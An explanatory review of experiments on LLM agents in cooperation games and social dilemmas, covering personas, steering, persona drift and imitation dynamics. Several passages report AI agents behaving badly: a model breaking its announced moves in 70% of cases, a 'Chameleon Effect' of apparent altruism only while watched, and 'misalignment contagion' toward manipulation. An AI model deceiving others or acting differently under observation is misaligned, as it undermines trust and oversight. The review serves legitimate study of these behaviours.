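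Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared the behaviours in the fishery using GPT-4.1-mini and found that first-mover and greedy agents caused the fastest collapse. Threats and panic buying took somewhat longer, and deception took longer still. Groups with a punisher survived longest, as expected, since the punisher cooperates until someone else exceeds the limit. Averaging the punisher with the other behaviours therefore makes a lone defector look less destructive than it usually was.

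The greedy prompt is also more extreme than its name suggests. One of its goals is to "deplete the area as quickly as possible for personal benefit", so the collapse came partly from following instructions. In the highest-scoring example plan, the agent takes 25 units a month until the stock runs out in the seventh month, for an expected total of 145. Each member of a cooperative GPT group collected 120 units over the full 12 months, and could have collected 150 if the four agents had shared the whole sustainable harvest. A self-interested agent that understood the game would have little reason to follow the greedy plan, so in that respect the greedy agent is closer to a saboteur than to an individualist in the sense of social value orientation.

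The other three agents could have withstood a steady demand of 25 units by taking only about 8.3 each. The groups usually collapsed, so either these three didn't cut back enough or the uncooperative agent responded by taking more. The damage also depended on the planning. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues used a single plan without checking, selection or revision, a combined score for survival, gains, equality and restraint fell to 51% of the cooperative baseline, compared with 16% under the full procedure. A test with a simple selfish persona may therefore considerably underestimate the damage one determined agent can do.

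### One disagreeable colleague

Most deployed teams of agents work together on a task rather than divide up a resource. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) tested disagreeable personas in teams of three that write software and teams of five that develop research ideas. The agents in each team share a goal and none gains by letting the others do the work, so these tasks aren't social dilemmas. The disagreeable persona is a list of adjectives, including "very unkind", "very uncooperative" and "very selfish".

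When every member had the disagreeable persona, software teams reached about as many milestones as usual with three of the four models, while research teams reached far fewer with three of the four. Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference to what the teams produce. A program has to follow the rules of its programming language however rudely the agents speak to each other, whereas a research proposal depends directly on their discussion. If this is right, a single disagreeable agent should do little harm to a software team.

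They tested this in a pilot with one disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary team, placed in the lead, second or third position. The table gives the ordinary team's average number of milestones, and what percentage of that number the other teams reached:

| Model and task | Ordinary team, milestones | One, in the lead | One, second | One, third | All disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, coding | 11.1 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 86% |
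| GPT-4o, research | 10.5 | 93% | 40% | 73% | 34% |
| Grok-3, coding | 14.2 | 87% | 50% | 54% | 77% |
| Grok-3, research | 17.0 | 80% | 76% | 77% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, coding | 12.1 | 76% | 44% | 84% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, research | 9.8 | 63% | 79% | 41% | 60% |

One disagreeable agent did clearly less harm in coding than in research only in GPT-4o teams. Averaged over the agent's three positions, these teams kept 93% of their usual milestones in coding and 68% in research. Grok-3 teams kept 64% in coding and 78% in research, and DeepSeek teams lost about a third or more in both. Keluskar and colleagues found that coding protected uniformly disagreeable teams, but that protection doesn't reliably extend to teams with one disagreeable member.

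Keluskar and colleagues recommend putting a disagreeable agent in the lead, where it can act as a critic. The lead was the least harmful position for GPT-4o and Grok-3, but not for DeepSeek. They also write that a team with a disagreeable leader can match or slightly outperform the ordinary team, but none of the 18 placements in the table outperforms it. In five of the placements, the team with one disagreeable agent did worse than a team made up entirely of disagreeable agents. Agents with the same manner may work together better than agents with different manners, but this is a small pilot and the pattern could be noise.

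The adjectives used to describe the agents may also account for some of the harm. GPT-4o's research teams reached 3.5 milestones when Keluskar and colleagues described all the agents as unkind and cold, and 8.9 when they described them as candid and sceptical of consensus. A developer who wants a critic should ask for one without using hostile language.

### One cooperator among four others

A single cooperative agent in a less cooperative group is the opposite case. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put five models in the same game: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and three open models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The agents differed by model rather than by persona. None was instructed to be cooperative or selfish, and Claude counts as the cooperator because of how it played.

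The agents played two games. In OpenCleanup, they score by eating apples, which grow only if the river is clean enough. Cleaning helps everyone but takes time away from eating, so a clean river is a public good. The agents also have to discover which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, the apples are a common resource. An eaten apple can grow back only while others remain nearby, so a patch eaten bare produces nothing more until the next trial. Each agent sees only its own score and can't talk to the others, but it keeps notes over five trials of up to 400 steps each.

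In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. Claude's agent noticed this and kept cleaning, writing in one note that another agent "never cleans" and that its own best role was to clear waste. The mixed team collected more apples than every single-model team except the all-Claude one. But Claude earned far less than it did among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

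In OpenHarvest, the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as uniform teams of the other four models, and Claude's advantage disappeared. Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow. In one run, it wrote after the second trial that "Apples held back mostly go to others".

OpenCleanup's notes record three agents besides Claude doing part of the work, so the arena doesn't show that one agent can keep the river clean alone. Claude may also have cleaned more partly because it was better at it, which makes cooperation difficult to separate from skill. In the first trial, all-Claude teams cleared their first waste after about 21 steps, compared with 58 to 70 for uniform teams of the other four models. With only three runs of each game, differences between individual models are uncertain.

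### Why one agent can supply a good but not save a stock

The two outcomes follow from what a single agent can do in each game. If nobody else cleans the river, one agent can clean it, and free-riders can't undo its work by eating apples. In the orchard, a restrained agent can only leave apples unpicked. It can't replace the apples that others have eaten, and they can eat whatever it leaves.

The GovSim fishery shows how little one agent's restraint can achieve. If all five agents want 20 tons a month from a full lake of 100, they empty it in the first month. If one of them takes nothing, the remaining 20 tons grow to 40, and the other four take all of it in the second month. The restrained agent has given up 20 tons, the others have gained 40, and the lake has lasted one month longer. One restrained agent can't compensate for four heavy users because it has only its own share to give up,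 whereas four restrained agents can compensate for one heavy user.

Guo and colleagues test this explanation more cleanly in a separate experiment with personas. All five agents were copies of GPT-6-Luna. Some were prompted to care about the whole group (cooperators), and the others to care only about their own score (defectors). The number of cooperators ranged from zero to five, with three runs for each number. Let C(x) and D(x) be the average scores of a cooperator and a defector when x of the other four agents are cooperators.

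In OpenHarvest, D(x) was higher than C(x) for every x. In OpenCleanup, an agent did better by defecting when the other four cooperated (D(4) was higher than C(4)), but did better by cooperating when none of the others did (C(0) was higher than D(0)). Apples grow only if someone cleans, so a lone cleaner that eats some of them is better off than an agent in a group where nobody cleans.

This supports the explanation, but it doesn't apply to public goods in general. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, a lone contributor earns less than it would by defecting like the others, so C(0) is lower than D(0). In their collective-risk dilemma, a lone contributor usually achieves nothing, because the group needs half its members to contribute. So a single cooperator can make a large difference only when its effort alone is enough to produce the good, or when the group is just short of what it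 needs.

The evidence for the common resource is weaker than it looks, because Claude stopped holding back, which a scripted altruist couldn't have done. The arena therefore doesn't show what steady restraint would have achieved. The presence of other models wasn't the only reason Claude gave up, since almost every agent in the all-Claude teams had also concluded by the third trial that holding back wasn't worthwhile. Those teams exhausted the orchard too, though much later than the others.

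## Do agents keep to their persona or take on the strategy of those around them?

In the orchard, Claude's agent first left apples to regrow and later picked them like everyone else. A cooperative agent can respond to exploitation in other ways, too. It can keep cooperating at a loss, or it can retaliate and return to cooperation once the others do. The difference matters because a group whose members retaliate and return can recover from a bad round, while a group whose members become permanent defectors can't. (An agent can also lose its persona because its user copies a more successful one, but that is the user's decision.)

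An experiment with a partner that always defects can't separate retaliation from a permanent change of strategy, because the agent defects in every round either way. To tell them apart, the partner has to defect and then cooperate again. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes such a test. Two agents each choose a quantity, and each unit earns less the more they choose in total, so they do best together at 3.75 each. In round six, the experimenters raised the partner's quantity to 5.625, the most profitable choice against an agent that stays at 3.75. The agent responded with 5, which is what both would choose if neither cooperated. When the partner then went down to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. The agent clearly retaliated and then went back to cooperating, although one betrayal followed by a concession is a mild form of exploitation.

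### Personas that cooperate at a loss

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) tested how personas based on the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test that sorts people by four either-or traits, respond to each other. Every type played every type, including its own, in ten games of a 20-round iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that always cooperate earn 60 points each per game, and two that always defect earn 20 each. If one always defects and the other always cooperates, the defector earns 100 and the cooperator earns nothing. The trait that mattered most was whether a persona was a "Thinking" type, which puts logic first, or a "Feeling" type, which puts people first.

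Most runs used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Qiu repeated the pairings with Google's Gemma 3 4B. The last column of the table is a calculation, explained below.

| Model and personas | Cooperation | Average points | Points if nobody adjusted to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Feeling | 76.4% | 41.2 | 36 |
| Llama, Thinking | 21.7% | 45.5 | 53 |
| Gemma, Feeling | 57.8% | 35.5 | 29 |
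| Gemma, Thinking | 2.1% | 31.5 | 43 |

With Llama, the eight Feeling types were the eight most cooperative, but on average they earned less than the Thinking types. The four types that combine Feeling with "Intuition", such as the Advocate and the Mediator, were the most clearly exploited. They cooperated steadily with each other, and both sides did well. But they also kept cooperating with the four types that combine Thinking with Intuition, such as the Commander, while those partners defected.

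Some of the Feeling prompts nearly tell the agent to cooperate, with lines like "Value harmony and cooperation". However, this wording can't be the main cause of the difference between the two groups, because the difference was slightly larger when Qiu gave the agents only the name of their type.

The calculated column shows how much the agents adapted to their partners. If an agent cooperates in a fraction p of rounds, its average partner cooperates in a fraction q, and neither reacts to the other, the agent can expect to earn

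1 + 4q − p − pq

points per round. With Llama's rates, Feeling agents would earn about 36 points per game and Thinking agents about 53, a gap of 17. The actual gap was only about 4, so the agents must have been directing more of their cooperation to partners that returned it. With Gemma, this went far enough to reverse the order, and the Feeling agents came out ahead.

The agents seem to have responded more to their partner's personality type, which the prompt named, than to how the partner had behaved. When Qiu removed the record of earlier rounds from the prompt, Llama's overall cooperation rate rose only from 49.0% to 49.3%. Agents without a persona of their own cooperated more with partners labelled as Feeling types and defected more against those labelled as Thinking types.

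A Feeling agent that keeps cooperating with a defector may not be forgiving it, since on average these agents cooperated just as much when they couldn't see the betrayals. The average could hide changes in particular pairs, and a larger model might make more use of the record of past moves. Still, a developer shouldn't take steady cooperation as a sign of patience, or count on the sorting by label, because a selfish agent in a real system has no reason to announce its type.

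### Making an agent agreeable from the inside

When a prompt assigns a persona, it is unclear whether the agent is following its character or just responding to words like "cooperation". In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) instead changed the model's internal activity during the game. They compared the activity under contrasting prompts, such as agreeable and disagreeable ones, to find a direction that corresponds to the trait, then pushed the activity along that direction.

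The agent ran on Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and its partners were scripts. Each game had ten rounds, and the payoffs were years in prison, so lower was better. In each round, each player served one year if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, it went free and the other served five years. The table gives the median rates before and after Ong and colleagues made the agent more agreeable.

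| How often the agent... | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates with a constant defector | always defects | 0 | 0.44 |
| cooperates when the partner returns to cooperation after defecting | random | 0 | 0.75 |
| defects in response to a defection | random | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Before steering, the typical agent never forgave a partner. An agent that retaliates but also forgives would score 0, 1 and 1 on these three measures, because it would give nothing to a constant defector and accept every return to cooperation. Steering moved the typical agent closer to these scores on forgiveness but further from them on the other two measures. Increasing agreeableness alone therefore made the agent more forgiving but also less retaliatory.

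An agent that cooperates with a constant defector serves two more years per round than if it had defected, and the defector serves three fewer. At a cooperation rate of 0.44, the agreeable agent serves about nine years more than the 30 it would have served by defecting throughout. It still defected in more than half of these rounds, so it had not become a committed cooperator.

When Ong and colleagues steered both agents in a pair towards agreeableness, the pair served 60% fewer years in total than an unsteered pair. That is close to the 67% reduction a pair would get by always cooperating instead of always defecting. But agents steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness also got the worst sentences relative to their partners. Agreeableness therefore helps a group if every member is sure to have it, but it is risky for a user whose agent deals with unfamiliar agents.

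The steered agents also became more honest. When players could announce a move before each round, the unsteered model made a different move from the one it had announced in 70% of cases. Agreeable agents typically did this in 0% of cases with an altruistic partner and 10% with a selfish one. Their honesty hardly fell with a selfish partner, even though that partner benefited from it.

### When cooperation is only a habit

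An agent can also keep cooperating because its model always cooperates, with or without a persona. Huynh and colleagues tested this in their collective-risk dilemma by grouping one model, given no persona, with five scripted partners. In each run, all five partners followed the same strategy, which was to contribute nothing, a fair share of two units per round, or the maximum of four, or to copy the group's average.

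When the five partners never contribute, one player's 40 units can't reach the target of 120, so the best response is to contribute nothing. The model can't infer this in the first round, but it can later. If it contributes two units per round, the pool holds 12 after six rounds. Even if all six players then gave the maximum in each of the last four rounds, they would add only 96 and finish at 108, so every further contribution is a pure loss.

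None of the five models consistently played the best response to its partners, and two continued to contribute after the outcome was settled. Huynh and colleagues call this kind of play a default. An experiment on whether an agent keeps to a prosocial persona when others exploit it therefore needs to compare the same model with and without the persona. Otherwise, the experimenter may credit the persona with a habit the model already had.

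Agents can also keep to their roles even when they are told the payoffs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen for a single round. In 12 of their 53 scenarios, the outcome in which industry pollutes and nobody acts against it was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. When the prompt included role descriptions, the agents almost never reached an equilibrium in these scenarios, even if they were shown the full payoff table. Without the descriptions, and with the payoffs shown, two Qwen models reached one in 65 to 90% of cases, but a Llama and a Mistral model did not.

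These agents chose at the same time and never met again, so the experiment can't show how other players influence an agent. It does suggest that an agent that has a strong role and has not yet been exploited can ignore an incentive to defect.

### Neighbours in a network

Qiu's network experiments are a useful starting point for asking whether cooperators can change other agents, because each agent's prompt included the share of its neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. In each network, 50 agents with mixed personalities played the prisoner's dilemma with about four neighbours each.

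Agents with the same personas cooperated much more when they could see a local norm. Qiu measured cooperation as the share of network links on which both agents cooperated. In a regular network, where everyone has four neighbours, this share was 47.8% with the information and 24.2% without it. The average payoffs imply that an individual agent cooperated about 67% of the time with the information and 43% without it. Visibility doesn't help in every game, though. In the public goods experiment with information networks, welfare was highest when agents saw nothing of their peers.

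In networks where a few agents have many connections, Qiu also changed the personas of the five best-connected agents, the hubs, to either Consul, a Feeling type, or Commander, a Thinking type. The table gives the share of links with mutual cooperation in three randomly generated networks.

| Hubs | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consuls | 67.5% | 70.4% | 54.8% |
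| Mixed types | 43.8% | 56.5% | 49.2% |
| Commanders | 28.0% | 36.8% | 27.5% |

Qiu emphasises the first network, where replacing the Commanders with Consuls more than doubled cooperation. The other two runs show that Commanders lowered cooperation more consistently than Consuls raised it. Compared with mixed hubs, Commanders lowered it by 16 to 22 points, while Consuls raised it by 6 to 24.

It is not clear how much the hubs changed other agents' behaviour. The first network has 96 links, so the gain from the Consuls is about 23 links. If each of the five hubs had ten neighbours, they would take part in roughly half of all the links, and the whole gain could come from their own games. Those links count only if the neighbours cooperated too, but the neighbours may have been willing all along and lacked a cooperative partner. To find out whether cooperation spread, Qiu would have to compare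 the games between agents that aren't hubs.

The shape of the network mattered less. Cooperation was somewhat lower in networks with more random long-distance links, and this ranking held in three repetitions with Llama. Qiu's explanation is that regular networks protect tight clusters of cooperators, but that doesn't fit the clustering measurements. The regular network had the lowest clustering of the four types tested, at 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the network with a few random links.

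### Cooperators among ordinary agents

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Each society has five agents, all running the same model. In each episode, every pair plays one ten-round match with the same payoffs as in Qiu's game. The agents are anonymous, so they can respond to a partner during a match but can't recognise it in the next episode. They do see unattributed records of earlier episodes.

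Either none, two or all five of the agents had a "Resilient Cooperator" persona, and the rest had no persona. The name recalls Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators, and this persona also cooperates conditionally. The prompt tells the agent to answer a defection with "mild and temporary deterrence", such as defecting for one round, and then to try cooperating again, so an agent that follows the persona perfectly will sometimes defect. The prompt also forbids defecting just because the match is about to end.

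The table shows how each kind of agent's behaviour changed in a mixed society of two cooperators and three ordinary agents, compared with a society of five agents of its own kind. Changes in cooperation are in percentage points, and changes in the timing of the first defection are in rounds.

| Model | Ordinary agents: cooperation | Ordinary agents: first defection | Cooperators: cooperation | Cooperators: first defection |
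|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +14.2 | 1.3 later | −3.5 | 1.0 earlier |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | +11.8 | 0.5 later | −19.0 | 3.4 earlier |
| Olmo 3 7B | +0.9 | no change | −12.1 | 3.0 earlier |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −11.5 | no change | −5.7 | 1.8 earlier |
| Gemma 3 12B | −8.9 | 2.9 earlier | −23.5 | 6.5 earlier |

The cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups with every model, but the timing of their defections suggests that they did not take on the strategy of the others. Gemma's cooperators first defected 6.5 rounds earlier in mixed groups but cooperated in only about 2.4 fewer rounds out of ten. If they had never cooperated again after first defecting, they would have cooperated in at least 6.5 fewer rounds. The drop in cooperation was smaller than the shift in first defection with all five models, so on average the cooperators must have returned to cooperation after defecting, as their persona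 required.

Jung and colleagues warn that the first defection is a less useful marker for language models than for people. People in such games often cooperate for a while and then defect until the end, while language models may defect early or switch back and forth. The total number of cooperative rounds is therefore just as important as the first defection for judging whether an agent has kept its persona.

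Jung and colleagues describe a split by model type. Cooperators made ordinary agents more cooperative in reasoning models (Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo), which write out a chain of thought before answering, and less cooperative in models with standard instruction training (Llama and Gemma). But Olmo barely changed, so the evidence for the positive effect comes from two small models, Qwen and DeepSeek.

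Another of their tests offers a better explanation. They had each model play 30-round games against scripted partners that were either generous or extortionate, and measured how much more it cooperated with the generous ones. The difference was 53 points for Qwen, 33 for DeepSeek, 7 for Gemma and 2 for Olmo, while Llama cooperated 12 points more with the extortionate partners. Qwen and DeepSeek, the two models that clearly favored generous partners, were also the two whose ordinary agents benefited from having cooperators around. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a cooperator can influence only agents that respond to how it plays.

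Ordinary agents may cooperate more only when they are matched with a cooperator. In a society with two cooperators, each ordinary agent plays half of its matches against them. If Qwen's ordinary agents cooperated 28 points more in those matches and the same as before in the rest, their average would rise by the reported 14 points. The published comparison combines both kinds of matches, so it can't show whether ordinary agents also cooperated more with each other.

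Qwen's written reasoning shows why a cooperative partner isn't always enough to make an agent cooperate. In one passage, the model calculates that if its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating will earn 3p points in the next round and defecting will earn 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Defecting earns more for every value of p, so a more cooperative partner doesn't change the answer. The calculation leaves out how defecting affects the partner's later moves.

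Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence reminding the model that the best move in one round may not earn the most over the whole game. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points. Qwen also cooperated more and defected later in mixed societies. The reminder made little difference to Llama, which hadn't been responding to its partners before.

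### Two players who always give everything

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used scripted players that, unlike Jung and colleagues' cooperators, couldn't retaliate. These "anchors" contributed everything they had in every round, so they could influence other players only through their example or the money they contributed.

Groups of ten played a public goods game for ten rounds, with zero, one or two anchors in each group. Every player started with ten tokens and chose what share of its current wealth to contribute. The multiplier was 3, so a contributor got back 0.3 tokens for each token it contributed. Earnings carried over to the next round. The other players were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, without prosocial or selfish personas. Hu and colleagues also varied whether players saw each contribution or only the average, and whether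 they knew when the game would end. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 108 sessions and 972 language-model agents.

Anchors end each round with fewer tokens than the other agents, unless the others also give everything. Suppose that in the first round, eight agents give 5.5 tokens each and two anchors give ten each. The pool of 64 triples to 192, and everyone receives 19.2. The anchors have nothing else, while each of the others also has the 4.5 tokens it kept.

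Without anchors, contributions started at about 55% of wealth and fell by 3.1 percentage points per round, or 28 points over the game. With one anchor, they fell by only about 0.2 points per round, and with two they grew by about 1.2 points per round. Making each player's contribution public changed the trend by roughly as much as adding one anchor.

These slopes differ across the three models. Gemini's is 0.044 higher than that of DeepSeek, the reference model in Hu and colleagues' regression. On the usual reading of such estimates, Gemini's contributions would have risen slightly even without an anchor. GPT-4.1 started with the highest contributions but had the steepest decline. The anchors were therefore most useful in groups whose contributions would otherwise have fallen, and a developer would need to know how a model usually behaves before deciding whether to add any.

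### Do generous players breed free-riders?

Hu and colleagues go on to make a less encouraging claim. They argue that anchors made the other agents more willing to free-ride, and that contributions held up only because the anchors had improved the group. To show this, they asked every agent in each round what share it expected the others to contribute on average. They then split its own contribution into three parts:

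contribution = others' actual average + belief error + strategic deviation

The belief error is what the agent expected the others to give minus what they gave. The strategic deviation is what the agent gave minus what it expected the others to give. For example, if the others give 60%, and an agent expects 50% and gives 45%, its belief error is −0.10 and its strategic deviation is −0.05. Hu and colleagues interpret a negative deviation as free-riding, since the agent gives less than it believes the others are giving.

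With two anchors, the belief error fell by 0.050 and the strategic deviation by 0.041. The agents were thus too pessimistic about the group and gave less than they expected from it. Hu and colleagues call this lower giving a moral hazard and attribute it to the safety net that the anchors provide.

But the anchors themselves change what every agent is measured against. Suppose an agent is in a group of ten without anchors, where everyone gives 50%. If two of the other nine players are replaced with anchors, who give 100%, the other seven still give 50%, but the average of the nine rises to (7 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 9, or 0.61. The table shows how the measures respond to several kinds of agents, none of which gives less than before.

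| Situation | Others' average | Agent expects | Agent gives | Belief error | Strategic deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two anchors, agent changes nothing | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Two anchors, agent updates only its belief | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Two anchors, agent gives more as it expects more | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0 | −0.04 |

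An agent that notices the anchors but doesn't change its behavior counts as a free-rider. So does the agent in the last row, which always gives 20% of its wealth plus 0.6 times the share it expects others to give. It contributes 50% without anchors and 57% with them, yet its strategic deviation falls by about as much as Hu and colleagues report.

The problem applies to any group with anchors. Let c be the average contribution of the eight language-model agents. Each of them faces seven others of its own kind and two anchors, so the belief error and the strategic deviation, added together and averaged over the eight, must equal

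c − (7c + 2) / 9 = −(2/9) × (1 − c)

This sum is always zero without anchors. With two anchors, it is negative unless every agent gives everything, so adding them must otherwise lower at least one of the measures. The only open question is how the fall is divided between the two measures.

The reported figures fit this well. They add up to −0.091, the value the formula gives when agents contribute 59% on average. A group that starts at 55% and adds 0.012 per round would average about 60%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from a regression across several conditions, but it leaves little to be explained by a growing preference for free-riding.

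A fairer test would compare agents with the same expectations. If agents that expect 60% give less in groups with anchors than in groups without them, the anchors encourage free-riding. Hu and colleagues collected the data for this comparison, but their published analysis doesn't include it. Until someone makes the comparison, the simplest description is that agents gave somewhat more when others gave more, but didn't match the full increase.

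### After the anchors have gone

The last part of the experiment tested whether the agents had adopted a norm. In an eleventh round, each agent played one game with "9 new strangers", without anchors or the contribution history. It kept only the last summary it wrote of its beliefs.

The number of anchors an agent had played with did not significantly affect how much it gave, but its model mattered much more. DeepSeek agents gave about 4.1 of ten tokens, Gemini agents gave considerably more, and GPT-4.1 agents gave very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the anchors produced temporary compliance rather than a change in values.

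This is a fair description of what the agents did, but the test is demanding. It changed the partners, removed most of the memory and ended the prospect of future rounds, all at once. A conditional cooperator with stable values could stop contributing because it no longer had evidence that others would contribute, and a person might do the same. Starting norms persist in some simulated fishing societies, so a norm can last while a society continues. The transfer test shows that the effect of the experience didn't carry over to a new group, which matters most to a developer who hopes to train agents among cooperative partners and then deploy them with others.

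The one exception was GPT-4.1's agents, which kept contributing more in the final game if they had played with two anchors and everyone's contributions made public. They were also the agents whose strategic deviation became positive during the main game. This positive result is more notable than the negative results elsewhere because anchors push the sum of the two measures down.

Hu and colleagues call it a "Chameleon Effect" and suggest the model was pretending to be altruistic because others were watching. They also write that it returned to self-interest when the scrutiny ended, which is hard to reconcile with its higher contributions in the final game. The exception comes from only six sessions and may not replicate, but it is the only result in the experiment that resembles a lasting change.

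### When the persona itself fades

An agent's stated values can change as well as its behavior, and the persona in its prompt may lose influence over a long conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suggested cause is that the instructions become a shrinking share of the text the model processes.

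How much an agent's persona fades during a game depends on the software around the model. Qiu's script put the persona at the start of a new prompt for every decision, so no long conversation could build up after it. The programs in Willis and colleagues' experiments have no prompt, so they can't lose a persona this way. An agent that chats with other agents for hours, as many deployed agents do, is at greater risk.

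Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested whether a ruthless group member makes this worse. Three agents talked and then chose whether to cooperate in each of five rounds. In uniform groups, all three had a default persona. In mixed groups, one had the default persona, one valued cooperation and the well-being of others, and one was told to win by any means, including lying. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and two related dilemmas.

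Chang and colleagues gave the default agent a long yes-or-no questionnaire before and after the game and scored how often its answers matched each of 12 traits. The table shows the percentage-point changes in two of these scores. Machiavellianism here means a willingness to manipulate others.

| Model | Agreeableness, uniform group | Agreeableness, mixed group | Machiavellianism, uniform group | Machiavellianism, mixed group |
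|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

With Llama and DeepSeek, the default agent's answers became less agreeable and more manipulative. The change was larger in mixed groups, where the benevolent agent didn't offset the malicious one. Chang and colleagues call this effect "misalignment contagion", but the other two models they tested showed no general shift of this kind.

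Chang and colleagues then tried repeating the system prompt, the standing instructions that contain the persona, before each turn. This often made things worse. Machiavellianism rose by 45 points with Llama and 38 with DeepSeek, and with Qwen it rose by 7 points, where it had fallen without the repetition. They explain that the prompt leaves out traits the model had from the start, such as agreeableness. Another, simpler reason is that the default prompt begins "You are a competitive game player", so repeating it reminds the agent to compete. Repetition might work better for a cooperative persona.

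Adding statements that the agent had agreed with before the game, such as ones about treating people with kindness, reduced the rise in Machiavellianism to 4 points with Llama and eliminated it with DeepSeek.

However, an agent that has just been lied to for five rounds may answer a questionnaire about trust differently without playing the next game any differently. Chang and colleagues also measured only the default agent, so their results don't show whether the benevolent agent kept its persona.

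Agents can also change for the better. In *MicroVerse* (2026), 25 agents compete for water in a simulated world and can rewrite the description of their values and goals. A ruthless agent can later add a limit that protects others, much as the greedy newcomer in the fishing village took less after talking with the residents. The change may come from scarcity or from repeatedly comparing the old description with the new one. It may also come from the model's training to be helpful and harmless, which would make a selfish persona harder to maintain than a cooperative one. There were only a few runs, all with the same model, so they can't separate these causes.

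## Which personas spread when users or agents copy the successful?

The mix of personas in a population can change even if every agent keeps to its own, because users can give their agents new instructions. If one user's selfish agent earns more than a neighbour's altruistic one, the neighbour may copy the selfish instruction. Researchers call this payoff-biased imitation, and they simulate it by having a population play, copy and play again for many generations.

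Willis and colleagues use a standard formula for the copying step, the Fermi rule. Each user looks at one other user at random and copies that user's setup with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

The payoff gap is the other user's payoff minus the user's own, and β sets how strongly that gap affects the chance of copying. With β at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−0.2), or 0.55. If the other user earns 0.2 less, the chance is 0.45, so users also copy lower earners, but less often.

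The small difference between 55% and 45% adds up over generations. If half the users start with the better instruction and the gap stays at 0.2, their share grows by about 2.5 percentage points in the first generation and reaches 90% after about 22 generations.

How strongly β affects copying depends on the unit of payoff. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 is the least a single agent could earn and 1 is the most, so with β at 1 the chance of copying never exceeds 73%. Huynh and colleagues also set β to 1, but they count payoffs in the units of their collective-risk game, where each player starts with 40. A gap of five units there gives a 99% chance of copying, which would fall to 53% if payoffs were divided by 40. The scale of payoffs can also affect which strategies spread. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that the largest payoffs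 produced more unconditional defectors than the smallest in all 80 versions of its evolutionary model.

### Personality descriptions that evolve

An early experiment applied selection to the wording of the persona. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) gave each of 30 agents a personality description of about ten words. They asked Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, what someone with that personality would do after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The 16 answers became the agent's fixed strategy.

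All the agents then played 20-round games against each other, and those with higher average payoffs left more copies in the next generation. The model had a 5% chance of rewriting each copied description to sound either more cooperative or more selfish, chosen at random. Suzuki and Arita ran 15 trials of 1,000 generations each.

Neither selfish nor cooperative personalities stayed dominant permanently. In the trial described in detail, agents cooperated only about 5% of the time until generation 300, with personality descriptions such as "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely." Cooperation then rose in stages to about 75% around generation 850, by which time the dominant personality was one that "thrives in teamwork". Around generation 900, a personality that prioritized its own success spread, and cooperation fell to 15%.

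But selfish periods were more common. Across all trials, the average cooperation rate was 31%, and the most frequent rate was about 18%. In a control experiment, Suzuki and Arita mutated the 16 answers directly instead of the description, and cooperation averaged 50%. They explain the difference by noting that a new phrase in the description can leave an agent's behaviour unchanged or alter it completely, so a population can stay stuck in defection for a long time and then change suddenly.

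Payoffs also varied with the words in an agent's description. Agents whose description contained "thrives" or "environments" earned some of the highest payoffs because they cooperated with each other. "Caring" and "genuinely" were also among the five words associated with the highest payoffs, but because they appeared in descriptions like "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings". Agents with such descriptions often defected successfully against cooperators. "Good" and "unwavering" were among the words most associated with being exploited.

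Suzuki and Arita generated a strategy from each description only once and then reused it, which weakens the design. Moderate descriptions produced quite different strategies from one attempt to the next, so a persona with such a description could spread or die out because of the strategy it happened to get.

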